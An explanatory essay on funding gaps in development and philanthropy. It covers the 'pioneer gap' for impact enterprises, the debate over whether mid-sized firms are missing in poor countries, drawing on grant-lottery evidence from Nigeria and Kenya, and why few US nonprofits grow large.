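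The pioneer gap explains only part of Husk's history. Grants probably helped Husk stay in business long enough to find a profitable model, and few private investors would have waited 15 years for it. But the early milestones tested whether Husk could build plants quickly and cheaply, and selling enough electricity proved harder. Sinha says the founders underestimated how long it would take to find the right model.

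He also says that Husk's biggest challenge is still a lack of capital, because rural electricity isn't profitable enough to attract the largest private investors. The company planned to raise another $400 million and then list its shares in 2027. If Husk is typical, money stays short after the middle stage too, and a funder who supports a firm through that stage may only postpone the shortage.

It is also not yet clear how much good the money did. By its own count in its *Q1 Report 2026* (2026), Husk Power Systems has connected more than 66,000 customers and benefited 2.2 million people. The World Bank is supporting a randomized trial of Husk's mini-grids in Nigeria in 2026, which should show more clearly what communities gain from them.

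### Enterprise philanthropy

Koh and colleagues call the Shell Foundation's approach "enterprise philanthropy", meaning grants and hands-on help that prepare a business for investment. They give it four features. Purpose means that the firm, its funders and its investors agree on the goal. A profitable proposition is a product sold from the start at a price that could sustain the firm. Husk charged a typical household about $2 a month for two light bulbs and a phone charging point, and never used its grants to discount the price. Progression means that the firm has to reach milestones, and persistence means that funders stay through many rounds of trial and error.

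Their example of a failure is the First Microinsurance Agency, which sold health insurance to poor families in Pakistan. The Aga Khan Agency for Microfinance created it as part of a project with a $5.5 million Gates Foundation grant, and Acumen invested $384,000. In Karachi, claims reached about $2.85 for every dollar of premiums. In the rural north, people who were already ill or pregnant were probably more likely to sign up, and an armed insurgency kept the agency's experts away until late 2009. Enrollment there still tripled that year. A guarantee from the agency and Acumen covered 90% of the losses, so the insurer behind the policies had little reason to insist on changes. The business closed, and Acumen wrote off its investment.

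This company didn't fail for lack of early money. Its grant from the Gates Foundation was more than twice what the Shell Foundation gave Husk, although the grant also paid for work in Tanzania. Koh and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a lack of shared purpose. The Gates Foundation and the Aga Khan agency wanted to learn from an experiment, while Acumen expected the company to break even within three years.

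That is plausible, but Koh and colleagues use these same two cases to illustrate the four features, so the cases are weak evidence that the features cause success. Progression and persistence can also conflict. In 2009, a funder could have cited the insurer's losses as a reason to stop, or the need for persistence as a reason to continue. Strict profit milestones might have ended Husk as well.

Success after a grant doesn't show that money was scarce, either. Koh and colleagues also credit the British government with critical early funding for M-PESA, a mobile payment service that about 40% of Kenyan adults were using by 2012. The grant went to Vodafone, one of the world's largest phone companies, which could surely have paid for a market trial itself. Vodafone more likely expected too little profit from the trial, in which case the grant changed how the company chose to use its money.

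Enterprise philanthropy also takes a lot of staff time. If every company needs a third of someone's time, as Husk did, a program officer can look after only three. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, donors are unlikely to give billions of dollars this way, partly because they would need to build a worldwide network of people able to do the work.

### Too little money or too few good firms?

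Many investors reply that they have money but can't find firms to invest in. Koh and colleagues cite a J.P. Morgan survey of more than 50 impact investors, who ranked a shortage of good investment opportunities as the second most serious obstacle to the industry's growth, after the lack of a successful track record. But founders complain that investors stay away when young firms need money most.

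Koh and colleagues attribute both complaints to the pioneer gap. Without early money, few firms survive long enough to become good investments, so investors who wait for such firms don't find many. This makes sense, but a shortage of good business ideas would produce the same complaints, because founders of weak firms also get turned down.

In an earlier study of 439 promising businesses in Africa, Monitor judged 32% to be commercially viable and capable of growing large, and found that 13% were already operating on a large scale. That leaves roughly 80 firms that could have grown large but hadn't yet, and about 300 that were not good prospects as they stood. A pioneer gap might explain why the 80 were still small, and perhaps why some of the 300 never found a workable model. But we can't tell from these percentages how many of the firms had looked for money and failed to get it.

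*Beyond the Pioneer* (Koh, Hegde and Karamchandani, 2014), which shares two authors with the earlier report, treats the pioneer gap as one part of the problem of reaching scale. A summary in *Editor's Choice May 2014* (2014) lists other barriers for firms that buy from poor producers, including a lack of suitable workers, weak supply channels and poor infrastructure. Early money helps only with the barriers a firm can pay to fix. Husk, for example, could train its own mechanics, but a small company can't build a region's roads.

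Acumen's founder, Jacqueline Novogratz, now partly agrees with the investors. In her May 2026 letter, *Impact Capital at a Crossroads*, she writes that impact capital grew faster than the supply of firms to invest in. She says many investors then moved to more developed markets and left good opportunities in poorer countries without enough money. Acumen's philanthropic investments still earn less than venture capitalists promise. Of the more than 200 companies it has supported, only one, which works on housing in the United States, has reached a valuation of $1 billion.

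Novogratz also reports that other investors later put in five or six dollars for each dollar of these investments. She doesn't compare this with what similar companies raised without Acumen.

### Ventures that got help and ventures that didn't

Lall and Park have since made a comparison of this kind in *How Social Ventures Grow*, using data on 3,401 young social ventures, some of which received grants. Grants led to more employees and better access to loans later, but had no effect on revenue or equity investment. This result is discouraging for enterprise philanthropy, which is supposed to attract investors.

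It doesn't rule out that the right grants would do better, since few funders work as closely with a company as the Shell Foundation did with Husk. The ventures with grants may also have been stronger to begin with. Awarding grants by lottery would avoid this problem, and economists have already done this with cash grants to ordinary small firms in poor countries.

Lall and Park suggest that lenders and equity investors interpret grants differently. A grant makes a venture more likely to survive, which should reassure a lender, but an equity investor might take the grant as a sign that the founders care less about profit. Isik found something similar in data on 8,300 ventures. Money from angel investors helped ventures attract private venture capital, while grants worked better with government venture funds. Impact venture funds responded to both, and each had a stronger effect when combined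 with the other.

Another test comes from accelerators, programs that give young firms a few months of training, advice and introductions to investors. Lall, Chen and Roberts (2020), in *Are we accelerating equity investment into impact-oriented ventures?*, compared 1,647 entrepreneurs who had applied to 77 accelerators with social goals, matching those who got in with similar ones who didn't. In the following year, the participants raised significantly more outside equity. The gain was larger for those who had spent more months in the program, and it didn't seem to come from accelerators picking obvious winners.

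But nearly all of the extra equity went to ventures in high-income countries and to all-male founding teams. Ventures in emerging markets, where the pioneer gap is supposed to be, gained nothing measurable. If investors stayed away mainly because they couldn't tell good firms from bad ones, a program that vets firms and introduces them to investors should help most where firms are hardest to judge. Low expected returns seem to fit this result better. Accelerators in poorer countries may also have had fewer investors to introduce, or a year may have been too short to see the benefit.

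Researchers disagree about whether impact investors reach firms that others would leave out. Cole, Jeng and colleagues (2023) found in *What Do Impact Investors Do Differently?* that impact investors were more patient than traditional investors, took more risk, and more often backed new industries and disadvantaged areas. But the study found little evidence that impact investors funded companies that couldn't have raised ordinary private money.

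Isik reached the opposite conclusion using data on venture-backed startups from 2008 to 2022. Impact venture funds backed social ventures that traditional funds had overlooked, and traditional funds then became more likely to invest in later rounds. This certification effect appeared only for early-stage ventures, and only when the impact fund knew the field well. This suggests that early support is valuable at about the stage where Koh and colleagues wanted more of it. However, both studies cover only companies that received investment, so neither can show how many of the firms that every investor turned down deserved the money.

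## Are mid-sized firms really missing in poor countries?

Development economists can use censuses and surveys that count firms of every size, including those that never found an investor. These show that mid-sized firms make up a smaller share of businesses in poor countries than in rich ones. But large firms are scarce there too, and economists disagree about whether mid-sized firms are especially scarce. Even if they are, that wouldn't prove that firms lack money. Experiments that gave capital to firms chosen by lottery provide better evidence on that.

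### Why firms might avoid the middle

A lack of credit is one explanation for why a country might have many tiny firms, some large ones and few in between. A family can start a tiny firm with its savings, and a large firm can borrow against its land and buildings. A firm that wants to grow from five workers to 30 may have neither enough savings nor enough property to borrow against.

Other explanations don't involve credit. *The Missing Middle, Revisited* (Tybout 2014) describes a common one, in which firms stay small to avoid being noticed by officials who would make them pay taxes and follow costly regulations. Suppose being noticed costs a firm $5,000 a year and that, before this cost, growing to 20 workers would add $4,000 to its yearly profit and growing to 200 would add $60,000. An owner who could manage 200 workers should expand, but one who could manage only 20 should stay tiny. Some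 rules also apply only once a firm reaches a set number of workers or amount of sales, which gives firms a reason to stop growing just below it.

Cheaper loans would help a firm that lacks credit, but a firm that is hiding from the tax office might not want one.

### One set of firms, two pictures

In a 2014 article, *The Missing "Missing Middle"*, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Benjamin Olken argued that there is no missing middle. They examined manufacturers in India, Indonesia and Mexico, including informal (unregistered) firms. They reasoned that if mid-sized firms were missing, a chart of the number of firms by size would have one peak for small firms and another for large ones. They found a single peak at the smallest sizes, after which the number of firms fell steadily.

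They also tested the explanations. Firms did not bunch noticeably just below the sizes at which taxes or regulations began. Large firms produced more per worker and per unit of capital than small ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if small firms were short of capital. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerns average output rather than the gain from extra capital. A tailor with an old sewing machine may produce little with it but still gain a lot from a second machine.

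Hsieh and Olken argued that the belief in two peaks came largely from the way earlier researchers had presented their data. Those researchers had sorted firms into a few broad size classes and plotted the share of *workers* in each, rather than the number of firms. A made-up economy with 1,000 firms and 4,000 workers shows how this can create a second peak:

| Workers per firm | Firms | Workers | Share of all workers |
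|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 950 | 1,900 | 47.5% |
| 10–49 | 40 | 800 | 20% |
| 50–199 | 8 | 800 | 20% |
| 200 or more | 2 | 500 | 12.5% |

The number of firms falls from each row to the next. But if a researcher combines the last two rows into "50 or more", the shares of workers become 47.5%, 20% and 32.5%, and the middle seems to be missing. If the researcher instead groups the same firms by combining the two middle rows into "10–199", the shares are 47.5%, 40% and 12.5%, and the dip disappears.

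### Thin compared with what?

Tybout replied that mid-sized firms could be scarce without the distribution of firm sizes having two peaks. The costs that keep firms from growing vary between firms and over time, and few begin at an exact number of workers, so they would make mid-sized firms scarcer without leaving a clear dip. He proposed instead asking whether mid-sized firms have a smaller share than they would in an "undistorted" economy, one without policies or market failures that hold firms back.

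Nobody can observe such an economy, so Tybout assumed that its plants would follow a Pareto distribution, a curve that other economists had found to fit firm sizes well. The share of plants with fewer than *x* workers is then 1 − *x*⁻ᵏ, where a larger *k* means more small plants. The share of all workers employed at plants with at least *a* but fewer than *b* workers is

*a*¹⁻ᵏ − *b*¹⁻ᵏ

Tybout chose the *k* that best fitted each country. This allows for the harmless reasons why poor countries have small firms, such as the goods people buy and how few of them live in cities.

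With *k* = 1.3, the value for Indonesia, the formula puts about 50% of workers in plants with fewer than 10 workers, 19% in plants with 10 to 49, and 31% in larger ones. So even the undistorted economy has two peaks when drawn this way, and the made-up economy above, which almost matches it, has no missing middle by Tybout's test. Indonesia does have one, because the actual shares were about 56%, 11% and 33%. Tybout reports how far each country departs from its curve, and from that we can work out the shares for plants with 10 to 49 workers:

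| Country | Predicted share of workers | Actual share of workers |
|---|---|---|
| India (2011) | 19% | 11% |
| Indonesia (2006) | 19% | 11% |
| Mexico (2006) | 13% | 10% |
| United States (2006) | 3% | 16% |

Tybout took the figures for India, Indonesia and Mexico from Hsieh and Olken, so the two sides agree on the data but disagree about what to compare them with. Mexico has a slightly smaller share of workers in mid-sized firms than India or Indonesia, but Tybout judges it nearly normal because the curve for Mexico predicts a smaller share than the curves for the other two countries.

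The Pareto curve also fits the United States worst, although its economy is presumably the least distorted of the four. Tybout suggests this may be because his figures cover only manufacturing, while the best-known study to find a Pareto curve in the United States covered all industries. The poor fit weakens the case for using the curve as a standard. But his broader point still holds, because the American middle is larger than the Indian or Indonesian one when the countries are compared directly.

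The result also depends on which sizes count as the middle. When Tybout used plants with 50 to 200 workers, India's shortfall shrank from 8 percentage points to 3. In 2004, China's share of workers in mid-sized plants was 15 points higher than predicted, even though its income per person was close to that of the Philippines, which had a shortfall. Poverty alone evidently doesn't cause a shortfall. Tybout thought that strong conclusions about causes would require studying each country in detail.

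### Firms that never register

Much of the earlier debate was about Africa, which Hsieh and Olken had not covered. *Firm Size Distribution in African Manufacturing Firms* (Tsaedu, Chen and Azmete, 2023) repeated both tests on Ethiopian manufacturers, and the results partly supported each side. The size distribution had only one peak, and firms didn't bunch below regulatory thresholds. But by Tybout's method, mid-sized firms' share of workers was too small. Counting firms instead of workers showed that large firms had also gone missing over time.

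*Deconstructing the Missing Middle*, by Abreha, Cirera and colleagues, also found a thin middle in the employment figures of four African countries, but only when informal firms were included. The World Bank's summary of that research, *Missing middle or too much informality*, calls the missing middle "an elusive concept". The thin middle was absent among new firms and emerged later, as informal firms stayed the same size while surviving registered firms moved into larger size classes.

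*Distortions, Informality, and the Firm Size Distribution* (Abreha, Cirera and colleagues, 2025), a later study by much of the same team, found less growth even among registered firms. It used censuses from Cameroon, Ghana and Rwanda, where fewer than 20% of manufacturing establishments had more than five workers, compared with 60% in the United States. Only 3 to 8% were registered and kept formal accounts, but those few were similar in size to American establishments. In Ghana and Rwanda, young firms were about as large as older ones, which suggests that firms there seldom grow much. However, each census covers a single year, so the data can't track individual firms as they age.

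Abreha and colleagues then built a model of Ghana's economy with two obstacles: a cost of entering the formal sector, and something like a tax that rises with a firm's productivity. With only the entry cost, the model put too many workers in large firms, while with only the tax it put too many in mid-sized firms, because the tax shrank the most productive firms and enlarged the least productive. The model came close to the real distribution only when it included both. An economy can therefore have many mid-sized firms because obstacles keep its most productive firms from growing larger.

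The model can't show how much of this is due to a lack of money, because it combines credit problems with labor rules and anything else that affects productive firms more. It also assumes that informal firms have little potential to grow. If that is right, lending to them won't produce many mid-sized firms. An experiment can test whether some tiny firms would grow if they had more capital.

### Giving firms money by lottery

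The Nigerian government ran such an experiment through YouWiN!, a business plan competition for people aged 40 or younger. Nearly 24,000 people applied in 2011 to start or expand a firm. The organizers invited 6,000 of them to a four-day training course, and 4,510 then submitted business plans, which judges scored. The highest scorers won automatically. McKenzie drew another 729 winners at random from the next 1,841, the group he studied in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2017). Winners received about $50,000 on average in four installments, the last two of which depended on meeting modest targets for sales and hiring.

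Because chance decided who won, the losers show what would probably have happened to the winners without the grants. McKenzie surveyed both groups several times, including during a severe recession in 2016, five years after they applied:

| Group | Running a firm after 3 years | 10 or more workers after 3 years | Running a firm after 5 years | 10 or more workers after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
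| New firms, no grant | 54% | 11% | 53% | 12% |
| New firms, grant | 91% | 34% | 77% | 23% |
| Existing firms, no grant | 76% | 17% | 76% | 15% |
| Existing firms, grant | 95% | 38% | 86% | 28% |

Three years after applying, new firms with grants had 5.2 more workers on average than those without, and existing firms had 4.4 more. McKenzie calculated that the program created about 7,000 jobs at a cost of roughly $8,500 each. That total includes the highest scorers, whose gains he had to estimate by matching them with similar applicants. The effect on average profits is less certain because profits varied widely between firms.

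Owners might have exaggerated their hiring to please a government program, so interviewers counted the workers they could see. The interviewers saw about three times as many workers at new firms with grants as at new firms without them. Firms that won grants may still have taken customers from firms outside the study, although McKenzie found no sign that the winners were cutting prices to do so.

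Capital seems to be the main reason for the growth. Three years later, winners with new firms had more than four times as much equipment, property and other capital as the losers. The training can't explain the difference, because the losers had received it too. The hiring targets can't explain it either, since most winners hired more people than required and kept many of them after the payments ended. Winning also made little difference to the owners' confidence, contacts or mentoring.

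Outside investors mostly didn't follow the grants, which is evidence against a certification effect. New firms that won were 2.6 percentage points more likely to raise equity in the second year, but the difference was gone by the third. Existing firms that won were slightly less likely to have a bank loan in the second year. Loans and equity were rare in both groups, so the grants had little private money to crowd out.

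Banks had reasons not to lend to these firms. McKenzie estimated the real return on the extra capital at between 0.4% and 3.4% a month, depending on the type of firm and the method, while a small firm's loan cost about 20% a year after inflation. The average return was about enough to repay a loan, but some firms earned much more and others failed. A bank earns nothing extra when a firm does very well, and it can't easily avoid lending to firms that will fail. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* found that the judges' scores didn't correlate with survival, employment, sales or profits three years later, and that machine learning did little better. If founders couldn't predict success either, the problem isn't that they were hiding information from lenders. Equity would suit such firms better, but hardly anyone in Nigeria was offering it.

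YouWiN! therefore found firms that could have grown but lacked the capital, which a count of firms by size could not have revealed. The lottery produced only about 160 extra firms with ten or more workers, too few to visibly change a chart of firm sizes in Nigeria, where 99.6% of firms have fewer than ten. Very few winners reached even 25 workers, so we can learn little from McKenzie's results about what it takes to create a firm of 50 or 200.

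They also don't show that money was scarcer at one stage than another. Existing firms, which averaged about seven workers when they applied, gained roughly as many workers from a grant as firms that hadn't started yet. The comparison is rough because the two groups were selected differently, but the similar gains suggest a general shortage of capital for small firms more than a funding gap in the middle.

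### Does a bigger grant help more?

A newer experiment in Kenya, which McKenzie describes in the World Bank's *Creating Jobs Through a Business Plan Competition*, tested whether firms need large sums to grow. One group of applicants went through a short selection process, and a lottery then gave 250 of them $9,000 each. In another group, judges also scored the applicants' plans, and a lottery among the top 750 gave $9,000 each to 250 applicants, $36,000 each to another 250 and nothing to the rest.

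After a year, the $36,000 grants had added about five workers per firm, and the $9,000 grants about half as many. After three years, among firms that judges had scored, the larger grants had added 2.6 workers and the smaller ones 2.0, too close to tell apart. Monthly profits had risen by $211 and $183, respectively. Firms with the larger grants had spent much of the money on rent, materials and wages, and later shrank. If growing had required one big purchase, such as a $30,000 machine, the larger grants should have done far better. These firms, at least, showed no sign of a threshold below which money achieves little.

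Most of the jobs at firms chosen by the short process didn't last. Judges may be able to identify a promising group without being able to rank the firms in it, which would reconcile this result with the finding that judges couldn't predict success in Nigeria.

McKenzie calculates that the $13.5 million in grants had produced 1,313 jobs after three years, and that the same money could have produced 3,042 if it had been split into $9,000 grants to 1,500 firms as good as the average firm the judges selected. But the judges' top 750 firms might have been better than the next 750, in which case the gain would be smaller.

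Grants can also make a firm grow sooner without making it larger in the long run. In Uganda, grants of about $400 per person to groups of young people raised their earnings by 38% after four years. *The long term impacts of grants on poverty* reports that after nine years, people without grants had caught up in employment, earnings and consumption. YouWiN! grants were more than 100 times as large, and their effects on survival and employment had already shrunk by the fifth year, though the recession may explain that. *Long-term impacts of winning a Business Plan Competition* (McKenzie and Okunogbe, 2023) sets out a plan to survey the Nigerian applicants again 11 years after they applied, which should help show whether the grants had lasting effects or only sped up growth.

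### Loans of middling size

Lenders and donors now often use "missing middle" in its other sense, a shortage of mid-sized loans and investments. In 2020, for example, Aceli Africa began offering to pay lenders in East Africa to make loans of roughly $25,000 to $1.5 million to agricultural businesses, and to cover part of the lenders' losses. The usual argument for such payments is that investigating a borrower has a fixed cost, so a $50,000 loan may be too large to make on trust but too small to cover the cost of a full check.

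Counting firms by number of workers can't test this argument, because tiny firms may need mid-sized sums. The typical existing firm in the YouWiN! lottery had five workers and annual sales of about $10,000, and it could win several times its annual sales. A shortage of mid-sized loans also doesn't mean that firms would do more with them, since the Kenyan firms got almost as much lasting benefit from $9,000 as from $36,000.

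The number of mid-sized firms in a country therefore doesn't show whether there is a funding gap. Firms may stay tiny to avoid taxes or because their owners can't manage more people, and lenders can't change that. A country with plenty of mid-sized firms may also still have many good ones that can't borrow. To find out whether $50,000 loans are too scarce, a lender could hold separate lotteries for loans of $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000 among firms that had been turned down elsewhere, and see at which size the extra profits and wages most exceed the cost of lending.

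## Why do so few nonprofits grow large?

Very few US nonprofits grow large. One possible reason is a lack of money, as with firms in poor countries. But a nonprofit may also stay small because nobody wants to keep paying for its services, or because it can do more good by getting others to copy its work.

### 144 nonprofits and 46,136 businesses

Between 1970 and 2003, 46,136 US businesses passed $50 million in annual revenue, but only 144 nonprofits did. These figures, the best known on the subject, appear in Alice Gugelev and Andrew Stern's Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the social capital chasm. According to Share Our Strength's *Dan Pallotta’s inspiring vision of nonprofits achieving Apollo-like aspirations*, the fundraiser Dan Pallotta has used this comparison to argue that Americans hold nonprofits back by making them follow separate rules.

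The comparison exaggerates the difference, because there are far fewer nonprofits than businesses. *Spotlight on Nonprofits* (Headd, 2019) reports that nonprofits made up 7.2% of US employers in 2016, or about one nonprofit with employees for every 13 such businesses. If the proportion was similar in earlier decades, and nonprofits had passed $50 million as often as businesses did, about 3,600 would have passed it, which is still 25 times the actual number.

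The count leaves out many large nonprofits. It comes from *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Fine, 2007), a study by the consulting firm Bridgespan. The study excluded hospitals and colleges, whose funding was already well understood, and organizations founded before 1970, although the ten largest US nonprofits dated from 1903 on average. The business figure apparently has no such exclusions. Younger nonprofits outside hospitals and higher education rarely become large, but nonprofits as a whole are not especially small. Headd found that nonprofit employers had 37 workers on average, compared with 20 for businesses.

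Later counts are higher but still show that few nonprofits grow large. *Why More Nonprofits Are Getting Bigger* (Bradach and Kim, 2016) found that 201 of the more than 200,000 nonprofits founded between 1975 and 2008 had passed $50 million, or about one in 1,000. *Funding Strategies of Large US Nonprofits* (Kelley, Isom and colleagues, 2024) found 297 among those founded since 1990, mostly using accounts from 2021. It did not adjust the $50 million for inflation, which explains some of the increase.

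None of these counts shows a shortage in the middle. *The Strengths Small and Midsize Nonprofits Build on* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonprofits with revenue of $3 million or less make up 87% of the total and raise barely 20% of the money. Those with more than $25 million make up less than 2% and raise 45%. That leaves roughly 11% of nonprofits in between, which raise about 35% of the money.

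### Inside the social capital chasm

Gugelev and Stern looked for the chasm by tracking promising nonprofits. From 142 that a group of leading US funders supported, they selected the 41 founded between 2000 and 2007 and found comparable data for 39. By 2012, 27 of these had reached the early scaling stage, at $2 million a year, but only eight had reached full scale, at $10 million a year.

About 30% of the nonprofits that reached $2 million had also reached $10 million. Some of the 19 that had not may have needed more time, since the youngest were only five years old and an organization growing by 20% a year takes almost nine years to get from $2 million to $10 million. The figures also stop at $10 million, so they can't show whether money becomes easier to raise above that size.

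Gugelev and Stern give four causes for the chasm, one of which is that nonprofits have no shares. A nonprofit can't use stock options to recruit experienced managers, and its founders can't sell it, so they have no financial reason to keep expanding. Mergers are also rare, because no shareholders would profit from them and senior managers often have a lot to lose.

Having no shares to sell also makes it harder for nonprofits to pay for growth. Miller (2013), in *Capital, Equity, and Looking at Nonprofits as Enterprises*, points out that income tends to grow gradually, while an organization has to add capacity in large steps, such as hiring a finance director. A growing organization therefore runs at a loss, often for years. A company can sell shares to cover the loss. A nonprofit with dependable income, such as a nursing home, may be able to borrow. But an advocacy group, or a charity trying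 something new, can't count on having the money for fixed repayments. It ends up making staff work long hours, paying bills late and letting its services get worse.

Miller's account explains why the problem might be worst in the middle. Founders can start small with unpaid work and credit cards, and established organizations can often borrow. Organizations in between could use a large grant as a business would use equity, but most grants are too small. Miller, who then ran the F.B. Heron Foundation, cites an average grant of just under $166,000 and a median of $28,462 for 2011. An organization that needed $10 million to expand would have to win about 60 grants of average size.

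Another cause is that the people who use a nonprofit's services are usually not the ones who pay for them. A restaurant that serves twice as many customers takes in about twice as much money, but a homeless shelter that houses twice as many guests has higher costs and the same income until it persuades someone to give more. This is a good reason for nonprofits to grow more slowly than businesses, but it applies at every size.

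Funders also dislike paying for anything except programs. Gugelev and Stern describe a norm that at least 85% of a nonprofit's money should go to programs. Under that norm, a charity with a $2 million budget has $300,000 for everything else. If it already spends that much and hires a finance director and a fundraiser for another $250,000, the share that doesn't go to programs rises from 15% to 24%. For a charity with a $20 million budget, the same two hires would raise it only to 16%. A very small charity can do without these hires, so the norm probably causes the most trouble for mid-sized charities.

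The evidence on whether such spending helps is contradictory. Chikoto and Neely (2014), in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, concluded that nonprofits must invest in administration and fundraising to grow, but not in high executive salaries. Chikoto, Ling and Neely (2016), in *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research*, used tax data from the same years and found nearly the opposite. Nonprofits that devoted an extra ten percentage points of their spending to fundraising grew by about 3.6 percentage points less over the next five years, and those that spent a larger share on executive pay grew faster. Neither study establishes cause, since a charity may spend heavily on fundraising because it is already in trouble.

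The fourth cause is that funders prefer short grants for particular projects. The International Institute of Rural Reconstruction, for instance, can easily get one-time grants to put solar lights in schools, but struggles to get money for several years of teacher training. Raising many small grants also takes time. In 2025, Kelley and colleagues interviewed 15 leaders of small and midsize nonprofits, who estimated that they spent half their time on fundraising.

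Gugelev and Stern add that foundations often pay for the early years but have little incentive to support later growth, and often couldn't afford to. This resembles the explanation that early subsidies produce more successes than later funders will pay for. They point out that foundations were the main funder of only two of the 144 large nonprofits. But Foster and Fine put foundations' share of all funding in the fields they studied at 5%, so we wouldn't expect them to be the main funder of many large organizations.

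### Building an organization and buying its services

All this could describe a shortage of two kinds of money. In *Nonprofit Growth Capital*, Overholser distinguishes paying to build an organization from buying what it produces. A donor who pays for a homeless person's night in a shelter is a buyer. A builder provides growth capital, which funds an organization's losses until it has enough buyers to cover its costs. Buyers have to keep paying for as long as the service continues, while builders should eventually be able to stop.

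Overholser illustrates this with a made-up nonprofit:

| Year | People served | Regular revenue | Expenses | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 50 | $10,000 | $200,000 | −$190,000 |
| 2003 | 253 | $110,000 | $240,000 | −$130,000 |
| 2004 | 645 | $505,000 | $581,000 | −$76,000 |
| 2005 | 705 | $619,000 | $617,000 | $2,000 |
| 2006 | 725 | $632,000 | $631,000 | $1,000 |

Builders put in $430,000, which covered three years of losses and left a little cash in reserve. By 2005 buyers were paying for everything, a point Overholser calls "take-off".

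Standard nonprofit accounts would hide this success because they count growth capital as revenue. A nonprofit that never reached take-off but found a new builder each year to cover its losses could report the same total revenue. Each builder might think it had helped create a lasting organization when it had only kept a failing one open for another year. Overholser thinks this confusion is a major reason no market for nonprofit growth capital has developed. He proposes that managers keep separate internal accounts.

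A one-time grant can count as regular revenue in these accounts if the organization can reliably replace it with a similar one. Classifying revenue therefore requires judgment, and a manager who is too optimistic about replacing grants will report take-off too early.

Growth capital gets an organization across the chasm if buyers are ready to pay for a larger service but nobody will cover the losses on the way. If nobody would pay the $631,000 a year, it only postpones the closure. Miller, who has spent much of her career arguing for this kind of capital, agrees that dependable revenue matters more.

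The charter school network KIPP seems to have had both. When KIPP had two middle schools, Don and Doris Fisher, founders of the clothing company Gap, committed $15 million to help it expand across the country. According to Bradach and Kim, KIPP later stopped depending mainly on philanthropy. Governments pay for children's schooling every year, so the Fishers could build the network without having to support it forever.

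### Large nonprofits and their main source of money

To learn who funds the nonprofits that do become large, Foster and Fine obtained good financial data for 110 of the 144. About 90% of these got most of their money from one category of funding, such as government or companies. On average, that category supplied just over 90% of the organization's revenue. The 2024 update gave nearly the same result. Kelley and colleagues report in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that 269 of the 297 large nonprofits got at least 60% of their revenue from one category.

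| Main category of funding | 2007 study | 2024 update |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 40% | 40% |
| Fees and other earned income | 33% | 30% |
| Companies | 19% | 14% |
| Foundations (in 2024, also individual gifts of $10,000 or more) | 2% | 12% |
| Individuals (in 2024, only smaller gifts) | 6% | 3% |

Two nonprofits in the update relied mainly on investment income. Most corporate support is goods, such as food and medicine. In the 2007 study, government also paid or backed most of the fees, for instance through Medicaid or student loan guarantees.

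The number of large nonprofits that depend mainly on foundations and big donors rose from 2 in 2007 to 33 in 2024. The 2024 definition was wider, but that doesn't explain the rise, because the nonprofits funded mainly by individuals in 2007 all relied on small gifts and so wouldn't have been added. MacKenzie Scott's gifts, which totaled $17.3 billion between 2019 and May 2024, don't explain it either. Ten of the 33 had received money from her, but Kelley and colleagues found none whose main funding category changed as a result. Of the 28 that already existed ten years earlier, 27 relied mainly on philanthropy then too. Philanthropy can evidently support an organization past $50 million, though it seldom does, so Gugelev and Stern's view that foundations stop at the early stages is less true than it was.

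A nonprofit can rely on one category of funding without relying on one funder. Youth Villages, which serves troubled children, gets more than 90% of its money from state governments, but the money comes from several departments and states. The health charity Population Services International got more than 90% of its revenue from the US Agency for International Development when its budget was about $4 million. By the time its revenue exceeded $200 million, it still depended mostly on governments, but these included those of Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

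Suppose one charity receives $100,000 from each of ten foundations, and another receives $1 million from a single foundation. Both rely entirely on foundations, but if one foundation withdraws, the first charity loses a tenth of its income and the second loses everything. Ten funders of the same kind give less protection when they all cut back together. The NonProfit Times' *Revenue Diversification Targeted By A Majority of Organizations* reports that 80% of nonprofit managers in a 2025 survey said federal funding policy had affected their organizations.

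### Does relying on one category make a nonprofit grow?

Bridgespan advises nonprofits to focus on one or two categories of funding. One reason to do so is that winning government contracts takes different skills from asking the public for small donations, and a midsize organization may not be able to afford experts in both. But a study that includes only large nonprofits can't show that focusing made them large. We would also need to know how common focusing was among nonprofits that didn't grow large. The same comparison is needed for the grants that Acumen's companies had received.

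Bridgespan's later research suggests that smaller nonprofits also often rely on one category of funding. *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 175 nonprofits working on civil rights, the environment or youth services. One category supplied at least half of the revenue for 74% of them, 11% had no such category, and the data for the other 15% were too incomplete to tell. Excluding the unclear cases, 87% relied mainly on one category, close to the 91% among large nonprofits. The threshold for large nonprofits was stricter (60% of revenue instead of half), so the real difference is probably somewhat bigger. But within the sample, size and reliance on one category were not correlated. Kelley and colleagues recommend focusing on one category, but acknowledge that data alone can't show this is the best strategy.

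Growth can also concentrate a nonprofit's funding in one source. If a charity gets $1 million a year each from government, donors and fees, and then wins government contracts worth another $47 million a year, government provides 96% of its $50 million revenue, even though the charity never decided to focus on it. The American Kidney Fund's history is somewhat similar. Until the mid-1990s, it had a mix of income and never took in more than $6 million a year. In 1996, a change in federal law stopped medical providers from helping poor patients with their share of dialysis costs. The fund began raising money from companies to cover those costs, and took in nearly $70 million in 2004. It chose to concentrate on companies, but the new law had also created a large need that companies were willing to pay for. Only a few of the 21 large nonprofits that Foster and Fine interviewed had known from the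 start where their most promising funding would come from.

A better test follows nonprofits over time, including those that stay small. Chikoto and Neely did this with US tax data for 1998 to 2003 and found that nonprofits with more concentrated revenue later grew faster. Their 2016 study with Ling showed that the result depends on how one counts. It covered 103,701 nonprofits and scored how widely each one spread its revenue:

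*D* = (1 − Σ*r*²) × *n*/(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of revenue streams the researchers distinguish, and *r* is the share of a nonprofit's revenue that comes from each. The score is 0 if all the revenue comes from one stream and 1 if it comes equally from all of them. A charity that gets half of its money from donations and half from government grants scores 0 if the researchers count both as "contributions", and 0.54 if they distinguish 13 streams.

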